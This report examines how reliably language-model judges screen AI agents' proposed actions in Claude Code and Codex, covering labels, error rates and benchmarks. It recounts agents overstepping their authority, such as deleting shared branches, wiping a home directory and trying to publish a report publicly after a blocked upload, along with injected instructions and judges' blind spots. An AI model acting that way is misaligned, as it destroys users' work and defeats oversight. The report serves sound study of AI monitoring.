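# Measuring how reliably AI judges screen other AI systems' actions before they run

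## How a model judge screens an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and send data. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents that can work directly on a user's own computer. In their manual modes, they ask the user before most risky steps. Users tire of the prompts and approve nearly all of them, and in 2026 both companies offered a second language model that can take the user's place, allowing or blocking a proposed action before it runs. This report calls that model a model judge; Anthropic calls it a classifier and OpenAI calls it a reviewer. The judge is one part of a larger gate, which also contains fixed rules that determine which actions the judge examines. Other vendors use similar arrangements. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a coding agent in which a language model reviews whatever the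 fixed rules leave unresolved.

### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, gives four reasons an agent might take a harmful action. The past incidents it lists came from overeagerness. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it, but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, and they can exist on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

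An agent can also be mistaken about what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. Sottiaux explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and had deleted the home directory instead. This happened most often in sessions with full access and no Auto-review, in which no judge screened the model's actions.

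A third reason is injected instructions, where someone plants text in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows it instead of the user's request. The last is misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

A gate should block a harmful action whatever its cause, but measuring how reliably it does so requires separate test cases for each cause. An overeager branch deletion contains no hostile text and looks like ordinary problem-solving, so a judge could catch nearly every planted instruction and still allow the deletion. Anthropic tuned its judge to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had real examples of.

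### One command through auto mode

Suppose the agent in the untidy-branches example is running in auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a judge handles approvals. It proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) such as `git push origin --delete old-feature`.

Claude Code first checks the command against the fixed rules, in the order that Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out, starting with the user's own rules. A matching deny rule stops the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the command run without review. Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the judge. Next, read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory run without review, except edits to a few protected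 locations. The user can inspect those edits afterwards through version control. The deletion fits neither exemption, so it goes to the judge.

These rules also cause errors. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. This is an error in the gate, and testing the judge alone would not reveal it.

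The judge receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not argue the judge into a bad decision, and the tool output because hostile text can enter through it. Without this evidence, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the judge cannot tell whether the name came from a real query or the agent made it up. In Anthropic's tests, performance on overeagerness cases fell when the judge also received the prose and tool output. When it received only tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Anthropic has since put selected facts back. For instance, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the state of the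 repository and passes the result to the judge.

In the March design the verdict comes in two stages. The first produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs at once. If it is yes, a second stage takes the same input with a different final instruction, which calls for careful reasoning before a verdict. The gate blocks only when both stages flag the action, and this has a simple arithmetical consequence. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the first stage clears, and *m*₂ the share of the remaining dangerous actions that the second stage clears. The two stages together then let through

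*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

of all dangerous actions, which can never be less than *m*₁. For acceptable actions the two shares of wrong flags multiply, so wrong blocks can only fall. The second stage buys fewer interruptions with more missed dangers, and Anthropic's measured rates moved in just those directions.

Much of the judge's reasoning concerns authorization, which is permission from a user or a policy for a particular action. Anthropic arranges the judge's written policy in tiers. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply no matter what the user has said. Soft-deny rules don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or if the user directly and specifically describes it. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The branch deletion fails this standard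 because the request was vague and the action was destructive and hard to reverse.

So the command does not run, and the agent gets the denial back as if it were the tool's output, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. The agent might then delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the attempt and asked the user what to do.

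After the judge blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action in the prompt. In March, unattended runs, which have no user to prompt, ended at either threshold. Under the current documentation, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action still does not run. If the judge times out or returns a garbled response, Claude Code denies the action.

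### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review covers much less of what an agent does. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that anything the sandbox permits runs without review. The judge reviews an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that trigger a review: a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, certain calls to outside applications, and a visit to a new website.

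The branch deletion needs the network, so under default settings it would also reach this judge. A local command that wipes the project's own source folder normally would not, because the sandbox lets the agent write there. In auto mode, that command goes to the judge unless an allow rule covers it.

The two companies also give their judges different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. This evidence often shows where a job name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever text the tools brought in. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low- and medium-risk actions can proceed where the rules allow them. High-risk actions need sufficient user authorization and no matching deny rule, and the reviewer denies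 critical-risk actions.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials within the last fifty reviews of that turn. The user can approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which few actions were reviewed and very few were denied. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The judge approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped to ask the user. The denials were about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so a block rate is hard to interpret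 without its denominator. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the approvals or denials were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the use case and the sandbox settings.

### Models and defaults now in use

Both products have changed since their makers first described them. In March 2026, auto mode's judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now names Claude Sonnet 5 as the default for classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers check the actions instead. In recent versions, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, although organizations with a healthcare-privacy configuration still start in manual mode.

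Auto-review is still optional. In OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, the recommended setting for most tasks is to ask the user, and desktop users must enable Auto-review before it appears in the menu. Its judge ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, at a low reasoning setting, when Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of its release notes, announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on August 31 for people signed in with ChatGPT. The reviewer has probably changed too, though the announcement does not name it. An error rate from the spring of 2026 therefore applies to the model and policy tested then, and may not apply to the judge that runs under the same product name today.

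### The four outcomes of a verdict

To score a judge, someone must first decide the correct verdict for each case, called the reference label. Comparing the judge's verdict with this label gives one of four outcomes.

| | Judge blocks | Judge allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Action should not run** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Action is acceptable** | False block | Correct allow |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of actions that should not run. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the number of false blocks divided by the number of acceptable actions. Prevalence is the share of proposed actions that should not run.

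In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, all of which go to the judge, and 20 of them should not run. The judge blocks 16 of those 20 and also blocks 50 acceptable actions. Prevalence is 0.2%, the miss rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, and the false-block rate is 50 in 9,980, or about 0.5%. The judge's overall accuracy is about 99.5%, but a judge that allowed every action would reach 99.8% without stopping any of the 20, so overall accuracy is close to useless here.

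Reliability and validity are separate properties. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same case. If a judge sees the branch deletion ten times, blocks it seven times and approves it three times, it is unreliable on that case. Validity is how well the verdicts track what they are meant to measure, which here is whether the action is dangerous and unauthorized. A judge that blocked every command containing the word "delete" would be perfectly reliable but not very valid, because it would block a file deletion the user had explicitly requested and approve a command that uploaded the user's passwords.

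### How this differs from grading text

Language models also judge finished text, scoring essays or choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and much of the research on model judges comes from that work. The same concepts apply to screening actions, but the conditions differ in ways that affect which statistics are useful.

A judge of text often gives a score on a scale, and researchers average over hundreds of items, so one odd score does little harm. When a model judges an action, it gives a single verdict that takes effect at once. If it wrongly allows the branch deletion, later correct verdicts won't bring the branches back. A wrong block usually does less harm. Anthropic says it typically leads to a single retry, because the agent often finds another way to do the job.

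Dangerous actions are also rare in ordinary use, whereas the designers of an essay test set can include as many bad essays as they like. Ten thousand logged actions may contain only a handful that should not run, too few to estimate the judge's miss rate precisely. Developers therefore collect dangerous cases separately or generate them artificially, and then have to show that these cases resemble what agents do in practice.

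Screening an agent's actions also differs from grading an essay because the agent responds to the verdict. After a denial, it proposes another action, so each verdict helps determine the next case. Replaying saved transcripts can show whether the judge would have blocked the original command, but only a live run shows what the agent tries next and how the judge rules on it.

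## What makes an allow or block verdict correct

Misses and false blocks are identified by comparing verdicts with reference labels, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like an error. The correct label for an agent's action depends on the command, on whether the user or a policy has authorized the action, and on what the action will do where it runs. Anthropic gives the example of a git push, which uploads code to a repository. Uploading a team's code to its own private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one is a leak.

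The label also depends on which policy is in force. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a repository's main branch among the actions its judge should block. According to its current documentation, the judge allows such pushes by default. A test case labeled "block" in March may now be mislabeled, even though the command and its effects are the same.

### The branch deletion as a test case

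In the branch example, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". To turn that request into a command, the agent had to decide that it included branches on the shared server, that "old" meant whatever its pattern matched, and that cleaning up meant deleting the branches without first showing a list. Anthropic labels the deletion as one to block. Under its March policy, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if the action serves the user's goal.

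A reasonable person could still dispute the label. Suppose the user is the only developer on the project and has already merged every old branch into the main code. Deleting the branches then loses no work, and the block is a nuisance. But if a colleague has a month of unmerged work on one of those branches, the block prevents real damage. The command and the request are identical in both cases, so someone labelling the saved transcript may be unable to tell them apart.

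One remedy is to label actions by how people reacted at the time. Anthropic built its set of real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. To measure how often OpenAI's judge wrongly blocks actions, Trębacz and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if the user had approved it. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those labels are probably wrong.

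Trębacz and colleagues also found disputed labels in their tests with planted instructions. The judge denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the judge allowed most of the missed cases because it considered the harm not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Where the researchers are right, the labels were wrong and the judge caught more than 90.2% of the cases it should have blocked. But reviewers who see the verdict before reconsidering a label may be swayed by it, so a fair correction would hide the verdict and also re-examine cases where the judge agreed with the label.

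A written standard of consent leaves less room for dispute. Anthropic's documentation says that to clear a block, the user must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it does not name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. After "don't push", the judge should block pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent thinks some condition has been met. By this standard, "delete old-feature on the server" would authorize the command in the example, but "you can delete remote branches" probably would not.

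### Recognizing danger and misreading consent

Judging consent seems to be harder for Anthropic's judge than spotting danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the force-push, deletion or infrastructure change as dangerous, but wrongly treated something in the session as permission for it. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the judge took this to cover a force-push. Elsewhere, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge applied that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The finding probably rests on few cases. If the misses came from Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions, of which the judge missed 17%, there were only about nine.

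*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that isolates this skill. Each of its fifty scenarios fixes every detail of one operation, such as the amount and the recipient, and places it in four contexts that differ only in the evidence about permission. The evidence permits the operation in two contexts and does not in the other two. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee's delegated authority is active, but not after someone has revoked it. The two contexts that permit the operation often do so by different routes, such as an active grant in one and an accepted handover in the other, so a judge can recognize one valid permission and overlook the other.

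Each scenario keeps the operation the same across four contexts, with blocking correct in two and allowing correct in the other two. A judge that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict in all four, so it scores 50%. This applies to a judge that always blocks, one that always allows, and one that has learned to block refunds and allow file deliveries, however well it ranks operations by danger. That last judge could score very well on an ordinary test set, where most of the refunds might be fraudulent and most of the file deliveries harmless.

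Three annotators with experience in security and access control independently labelled all 200 contexts, using the same policy, request and evidence that the judges would receive. All three agreed on 186, which gives a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters beyond chance) of 0.91. They discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority's label in three. Jing and colleagues also rewrote the policies as formal expressions, and two separately written programs reproduced 198 of the labels. The other two contexts remained unresolved. In one, someone has withdrawn an audit approval while a separate marketing approval remains active, and the text does not restate who issued the marketing approval. The annotators read that approval as valid, but the text, read strictly, does not establish that.

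This is strong agreement for judgments about permission, but it helped that the annotators saw the four contexts of a scenario together. That makes the decisive difference easier to spot than it is for a judge that receives one context at a time. The annotators still wrote notes on how they had interpreted 67 of the 200.

Jing and colleagues tested eight configurations, each a model with its own instructions and settings, on 160 contexts from forty of the scenarios. Half were lawful and half forbidden. An "allow" verdict ran the operation in a local simulation, and with any other output it did not run.

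| Configuration | Forbidden operations run (of 80) | Lawful operations run (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard, which Jing and colleagues included as a control, sorts text by a fixed list of harmful topics. It allowed every permitted operation and 90% of the forbidden ones. A refund is not harmful content whether or not an employee is allowed to issue it, so a filter for harmful content is little use for checking whether an action is permitted.

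Two configurations made no errors, so these scenarios cannot show which is better, but their results differ on a second part of the benchmark. It uses 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two software systems that compute permissions from formal rules. The systems' own decisions serve as the labels. Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of these requests. Its one wrong approval let a user view a top-level folder when he owned only a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard was correct on 84.2%, mainly because it refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. For example, it refused to let an employee view an expense she had submitted, although the rules indirectly gave her that right. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

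The eight configurations don't include the judges that run in Claude Code and Codex, and only 24 of the 160 contexts concern software operations, so the scores are weak evidence about either product. But a developer could use the same design to test a judge of shell commands. For example, they could place the branch deletion in four contexts: two where the user has authorized it by different routes, one where the user has authorized deleting only local branches, and one where the user has withdrawn the authorization.

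### When a block contains no verdict

As a sensible precaution, a gate normally blocks an action if its judge fails to answer, but this can make a broken judge look strict. Jing and colleagues demonstrated this with a format they call structured review, in which the model must state the policy's requirements, its findings, the supporting evidence and its decision.

In one run with Qwen3.5-9B, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but only 22 were correctly denied. The other 58 were stopped by default because the software could not read the model's output. The same fault stopped 67 of the 80 lawful operations, and only ten went ahead.

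The failure recurred in three further runs, where structured review left 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs without a usable verdict for Qwen3.5-9B, and 48 to 50 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Jing and colleagues then kept the same instructions but forced the model to follow a valid format as it wrote, which made every output usable. Under the conditions of the first run, the number of lawful operations that went ahead rose from 10 to 71, and still no forbidden operation did. The format contains no information about permissions, so the gain came from verdicts that had previously been lost to invalid formatting.

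A simpler prompt that asked only for a decision had allowed 60 lawful operations. The repaired version allowed 13 others but blocked 2 of those 60, including a $75 refund within an employee's active $100 limit. The improved total does not show these losses, so Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a fixed list of lawful requests in advance and checking that each one still goes through after any change to the judge.

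According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code marks a blocked action as "Not run" when the check produced no usable answer, and gives a reason when the judge ruled against the action. The list of recent denials includes only blocks where the judge gave a verdict, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would miss the failed reviews. Those failures matter to users and should have their own rate, because counting them as correct denials would credit the judge with decisions it never made and make it look more accurate than it is.

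### The same command in two workspaces

Even when the user's wishes are clear, the judge has to know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, where `clean` runs a list of steps defined in the project's Makefile. In one workspace those steps delete only the build folder, which the second command recreates, but in another they delete the source code and the repository's history.

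A judge that receives only the request and the command gets the same input in both workspaces. If it blocks that input with probability *p*, it misses the dangerous case with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Stricter instructions raise *p*, which reduces misses but increases false blocks by the same amount. Only further evidence can reduce the sum.

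Auto mode's judge may not have the contents of a Makefile. It receives the agent's tool calls, so it has the contents if the agent wrote the Makefile during the session. If the Makefile came with the project, the agent may have read it, but the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the judge don't include the result of that read.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe twin. In a dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The safe twin has the same request, command and surrounding files, but its tool does only the requested job. Wu and colleagues ran every tool to confirm what it did, so any block of a safe twin's command is known to be false without an annotator's judgment.

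Their own gate, CAPER, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, runs the command there with the network off, and records file changes, connection attempts and reads of passwords or keys. A language model then receives a short report of these effects, along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. If the model allows the action, the container keeps the result. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

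| Gate | Dangerous tasks in which it blocked the harmful command | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode, with gpt-5.6-luna as judge | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first four gates decide from text, and they blocked dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts at almost the same rate, as expected from the arithmetic. CAPER blocked the two at different rates because its judge had evidence that differed between them.

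Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program with its own rules and judge instructions, but they used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, as the judge. The auto mode row therefore does not measure the judge that Anthropic ships. Another model might block far more or far fewer of these commands, but it would still struggle to tell a dangerous task from its twin without evidence of what the tool does. In a closer comparison, they kept Claude Code, the agent and the judge model the same and replaced only the built-in review with CAPER. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

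Wu and colleagues also tested CAPER's own judge without the report of effects. It was far more cautious than the other text-based gates, and 17.6% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then had a model read the code and predict the effects. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge blocked the same share of safe twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that the model could not read. When the judge was given the observed effects instead, it blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm.

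Running a command in advance can't always show what it will do, because a tool may behave differently the second time or change its behavior when it detects a sandbox. CAPER also can't observe effects outside the container. If an agent proposed the branch deletion, CAPER would record an attempt to contact the server, but the command already shows which branch would be deleted. The judge instead lacks knowledge of what the user meant.

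Wu and colleagues also used SABER, an existing benchmark of coding tasks, and found errors in its labels. SABER labels a run harmful if any of several checks is triggered, including text patterns and rules that infer a command's effects from its wording. It had counted a search for the word "scp" as a use of scp, a program that copies files between machines, and had counted writing a script as running it. In one task it had treated `git branch -d`, which normally does not delete unmerged work, as `git branch -D`, which does. Correcting the labels lowered the measured rate of harm from 22.9% to 19.7% with no gate and from 9.0% to 6.7% with CAPER. CAPER had the lowest rate under both sets of labels.

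### Choosing what the judge sees

CAPER's results seem to favour giving the judge more information, whereas Anthropic's judge did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic does not give the size of the drop, but suggests that the judge works better with a short transcript, which gives the agent fewer chances to make its action look good.

The two findings are compatible because both the added material and the dangers differed. Anthropic had added the agent's own account and raw tool output, while CAPER's report comes from an independent recording of what the command did and had a median length of under one kilobyte on SABER. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had already recognized the danger, so more text about the action would not have supplied the missing consent. In the twin tasks, the judge could not see the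 danger without the report.

Wu and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the effect that Anthropic described. When their judge received the report of effects and the command but no conversation, one of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the judge blocked no twins. When it also received the full conversation, eight ended in harm. Each task ran only once, so the difference could partly be due to chance. The benchmark also favours the shorter input, because its users never ask for the hidden damage and their messages cannot justify it. In a real session, the user may have asked for a deletion that would otherwise count as damage, which is why Anthropic's judge still receives the user's messages.

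Anthropic has since given its judge more facts, including whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Users can also attach notes to a tool's result for the judge to read.

When the evidence is still missing, the policy can require the judge to block the action until the agent supplies it. Under Anthropic's current rules, the judge blocks a forced deletion such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation it receives doesn't show what the variable stands for. The agent can clear the block by rerunning the command with the actual path written out.

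This rule complicates the reference label. Suppose the variable pointed to an empty temporary folder. The block was wrong if judged by the deletion's consequences, but correct under the policy, because the judge could not have known the folder was empty. The opposite can happen in a long session, where Claude Code shortens old conversation to save space and may drop the message in which the user said "don't push". If the judge then allows a push, the verdict is wrong on the full record but reasonable on the record the judge received.

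An evaluator has to choose whether to base labels on all the facts or only on what the judge received, and state that choice. Using all the facts measures the gate as users experience it, including the effects of whatever its designers withheld from the judge. Using only what the judge received measures how well the judge reasons. In that case, no single label for `make clean` is right in both workspaces, so a fair test of reasoning would either leave it out or accept a request for more information as the correct answer.

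### When the test gives the answer away

A test can also supply evidence that a real session would lack. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found this while building a benchmark to measure how often agents exceeded what the user had authorized when no judge screened their actions. The requests were harmless, such as tidying a folder that contains both rubbish and the only copy of a project's passwords. The first 76 scenarios each came in two versions that differed only in a passage headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do.

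With that passage in place, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped. Without it, the agent overstepped in 13 of 76 scenarios (17.1%). Removing the passage also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. Qu and colleagues conclude that the passage changed the task. An agent can check its actions against a written boundary, but real users usually leave the agent to work the boundary out.

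The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. In their full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the prompt style, files and distractions, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The experiment measured agents, so 17.1% is not a judge's error rate. But a judge reads the same user messages, so the same flaw could affect its tests. If a test transcript states that the user has authorized only local deletions, the judge only has to compare that sentence with the command. AuthorizationPairs supplies a written policy and written evidence in every case, which may partly explain why two configurations scored perfectly. In contrast, the consent that Anthropic's judge misread was a loose phrase like "Clean up the PR", with no policy defining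 its scope. A developer could test whether an explicit statement of scope makes the judge's task easier by running the judge on each case with and without one.

Removing the statement makes the test more realistic but makes the label harder to defend. Qu and colleagues scored their runs with fixed rules, then asked two people to review 50 of them. The reviewers disagreed with each other on six. The rules had flagged 25 of the runs as overeager, and the human labels supported 19 of those flags. Both reviewers could see the rules' verdict before giving their own, so reviewers who couldn't see it might have agreed with the rules less often.

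## Missed dangerous actions and wrongly blocked safe ones

The miss rate and the false-block rate are simple to calculate once an evaluator has settled the labels. Anthropic published both for auto mode in March 2026. It measured the false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls made by its employees' agents. It measured one miss rate on the 52 real overeager actions and another on 1,000 generated attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised. These attempts included uploading sensitive data, pushing to untrusted repositories and placing passwords in web addresses.

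| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Generated data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the safe actions that the first had wrongly flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had rightly flagged.

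Anthropic does not say how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were safe. If it counted every block as a mistake, the true false-block rate is slightly below 0.4%. Anthropic also does not say whether the sample included calls that the fixed rules allow without review. If so, the false-block rate among calls that reached the judge was higher.

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved and blocked the other 0.9%. Its recall, the share of dangerous actions it blocked, was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions (9.7% missed). These actions covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Recall was 99.3% on planted instructions (0.7% missed) and 96.1% (3.9% missed) on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test that scores whole agent sessions.

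Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate how precise these figures are. A miss rate of 9.7% would have a confidence interval of about 5% to 17% if it came from 100 cases, and about 8% to 12% if it came from 1,000.

The MonitoringBench figure also measures an easier task than the other figures do. A session counted as caught if the judge would have rejected any action in it, so wrongly blocking a safe action also counted as a catch. If a judge had an independent 0.9% chance of wrongly blocking each safe action, it would block at least one safe action in 36% of sessions with 50 safe actions and one dangerous one. Those sessions would count as caught even if the judge always missed the dangerous action.

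OpenAI's judge may not be better than Anthropic's, even though its miss rate was 9.7% and Anthropic's was 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. The choice of cases matters a great deal, since Anthropic's judge missed overeager actions at three times the rate it missed generated data leaks.

### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases corresponds to nine misses. Another 52 cases of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples and rare errors. If a judge missed none of its cases, for instance, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the judge perfect. The Wilson interval, which Wu and colleagues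 also use, avoids this. Its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With nine misses in 52, the limits are 9.4% and 29.7%. The judge may therefore miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three.

Even this interval is approximate. The first stage's reported miss rate of 6.6% can't come from a single run over 52 cases, because three misses would give 5.8% and four would give 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same cases. That would reduce the effect of variation in the judge's answers, but it would not make the 52 cases more representative of everything agents do wrong.

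The interval also leaves out errors unrelated to sample size. Anthropic tuned the first stage to catch more of the actions in this set, so the 6.6% is probably too low. The 17% could be too, since the second stage reviews only what the first flags. A set not used for tuning would give a fairer estimate.

If a judge's true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, it catches all of *n* dangerous actions with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *m* is below some limit, an evaluator needs enough cases that a judge with a miss rate at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. A limit of 5% requires 59 cases without a miss, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. For the 5% limit, the evaluator needs 93 cases if the judge misses one and 124 if it misses two.

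Real dangerous actions are too rare to collect easily in such numbers. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, an evaluator would have to label about 299,000 randomly chosen actions to find 299 dangerous ones. Generated cases are easier to produce, but they are often variations on a few templates. If a judge misreads one template, it may fail on every variation, so 300 such cases can provide far less information than 300 unrelated ones.

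Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested five gates on thousands of tool calls built from 97 tasks, and allowed for the similarity between calls from the same task. To calculate their intervals, they repeatedly drew 97 tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result from all the calls belonging to those tasks. Drawing individual calls would have counted one misunderstanding of a task as many separate observations and made the intervals too narrow. They also found that using only a quarter of each task's calls gave nearly the same scores, so further calls from the same tasks added little. Many of Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls may likewise come from the same sessions. The interval of 0.3% to 0.5% treats them as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

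### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Most of a judge's blocks can be wrong even when its false-block rate is low. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 actions from an agent, and 10 of them are dangerous. It misses 2 of the dangerous actions and blocks 40 safe ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-block rate is 0.4%, close to the rates Anthropic published. Only 8 of its 48 blocks, or 17%, are correct.

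The reason is that the safe actions outnumber the dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more blocks than the dangerous actions can. If π is prevalence, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*).

With the same judge, this share depends almost entirely on how often the agent proposes something dangerous.

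| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 36 | 96% |

A test set in which half the cases are dangerous will therefore make a judge's blocks look far more trustworthy than they are in daily use. If a company gives its staff a more careful agent without changing the judge, a larger share of the blocks will be wrong, and users may conclude that the judge has got worse.

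In OpenAI's internal snapshot, the judge denied 7 of 720 reviewed actions, and all seven could have been safe. Trębacz and colleagues measured a 0.9% denial rate on user-approved requests. At that rate, a judge would deny six or seven of 720 acceptable actions. The snapshot is only illustrative, but its denials are not evidence that the judge stopped anything dangerous.

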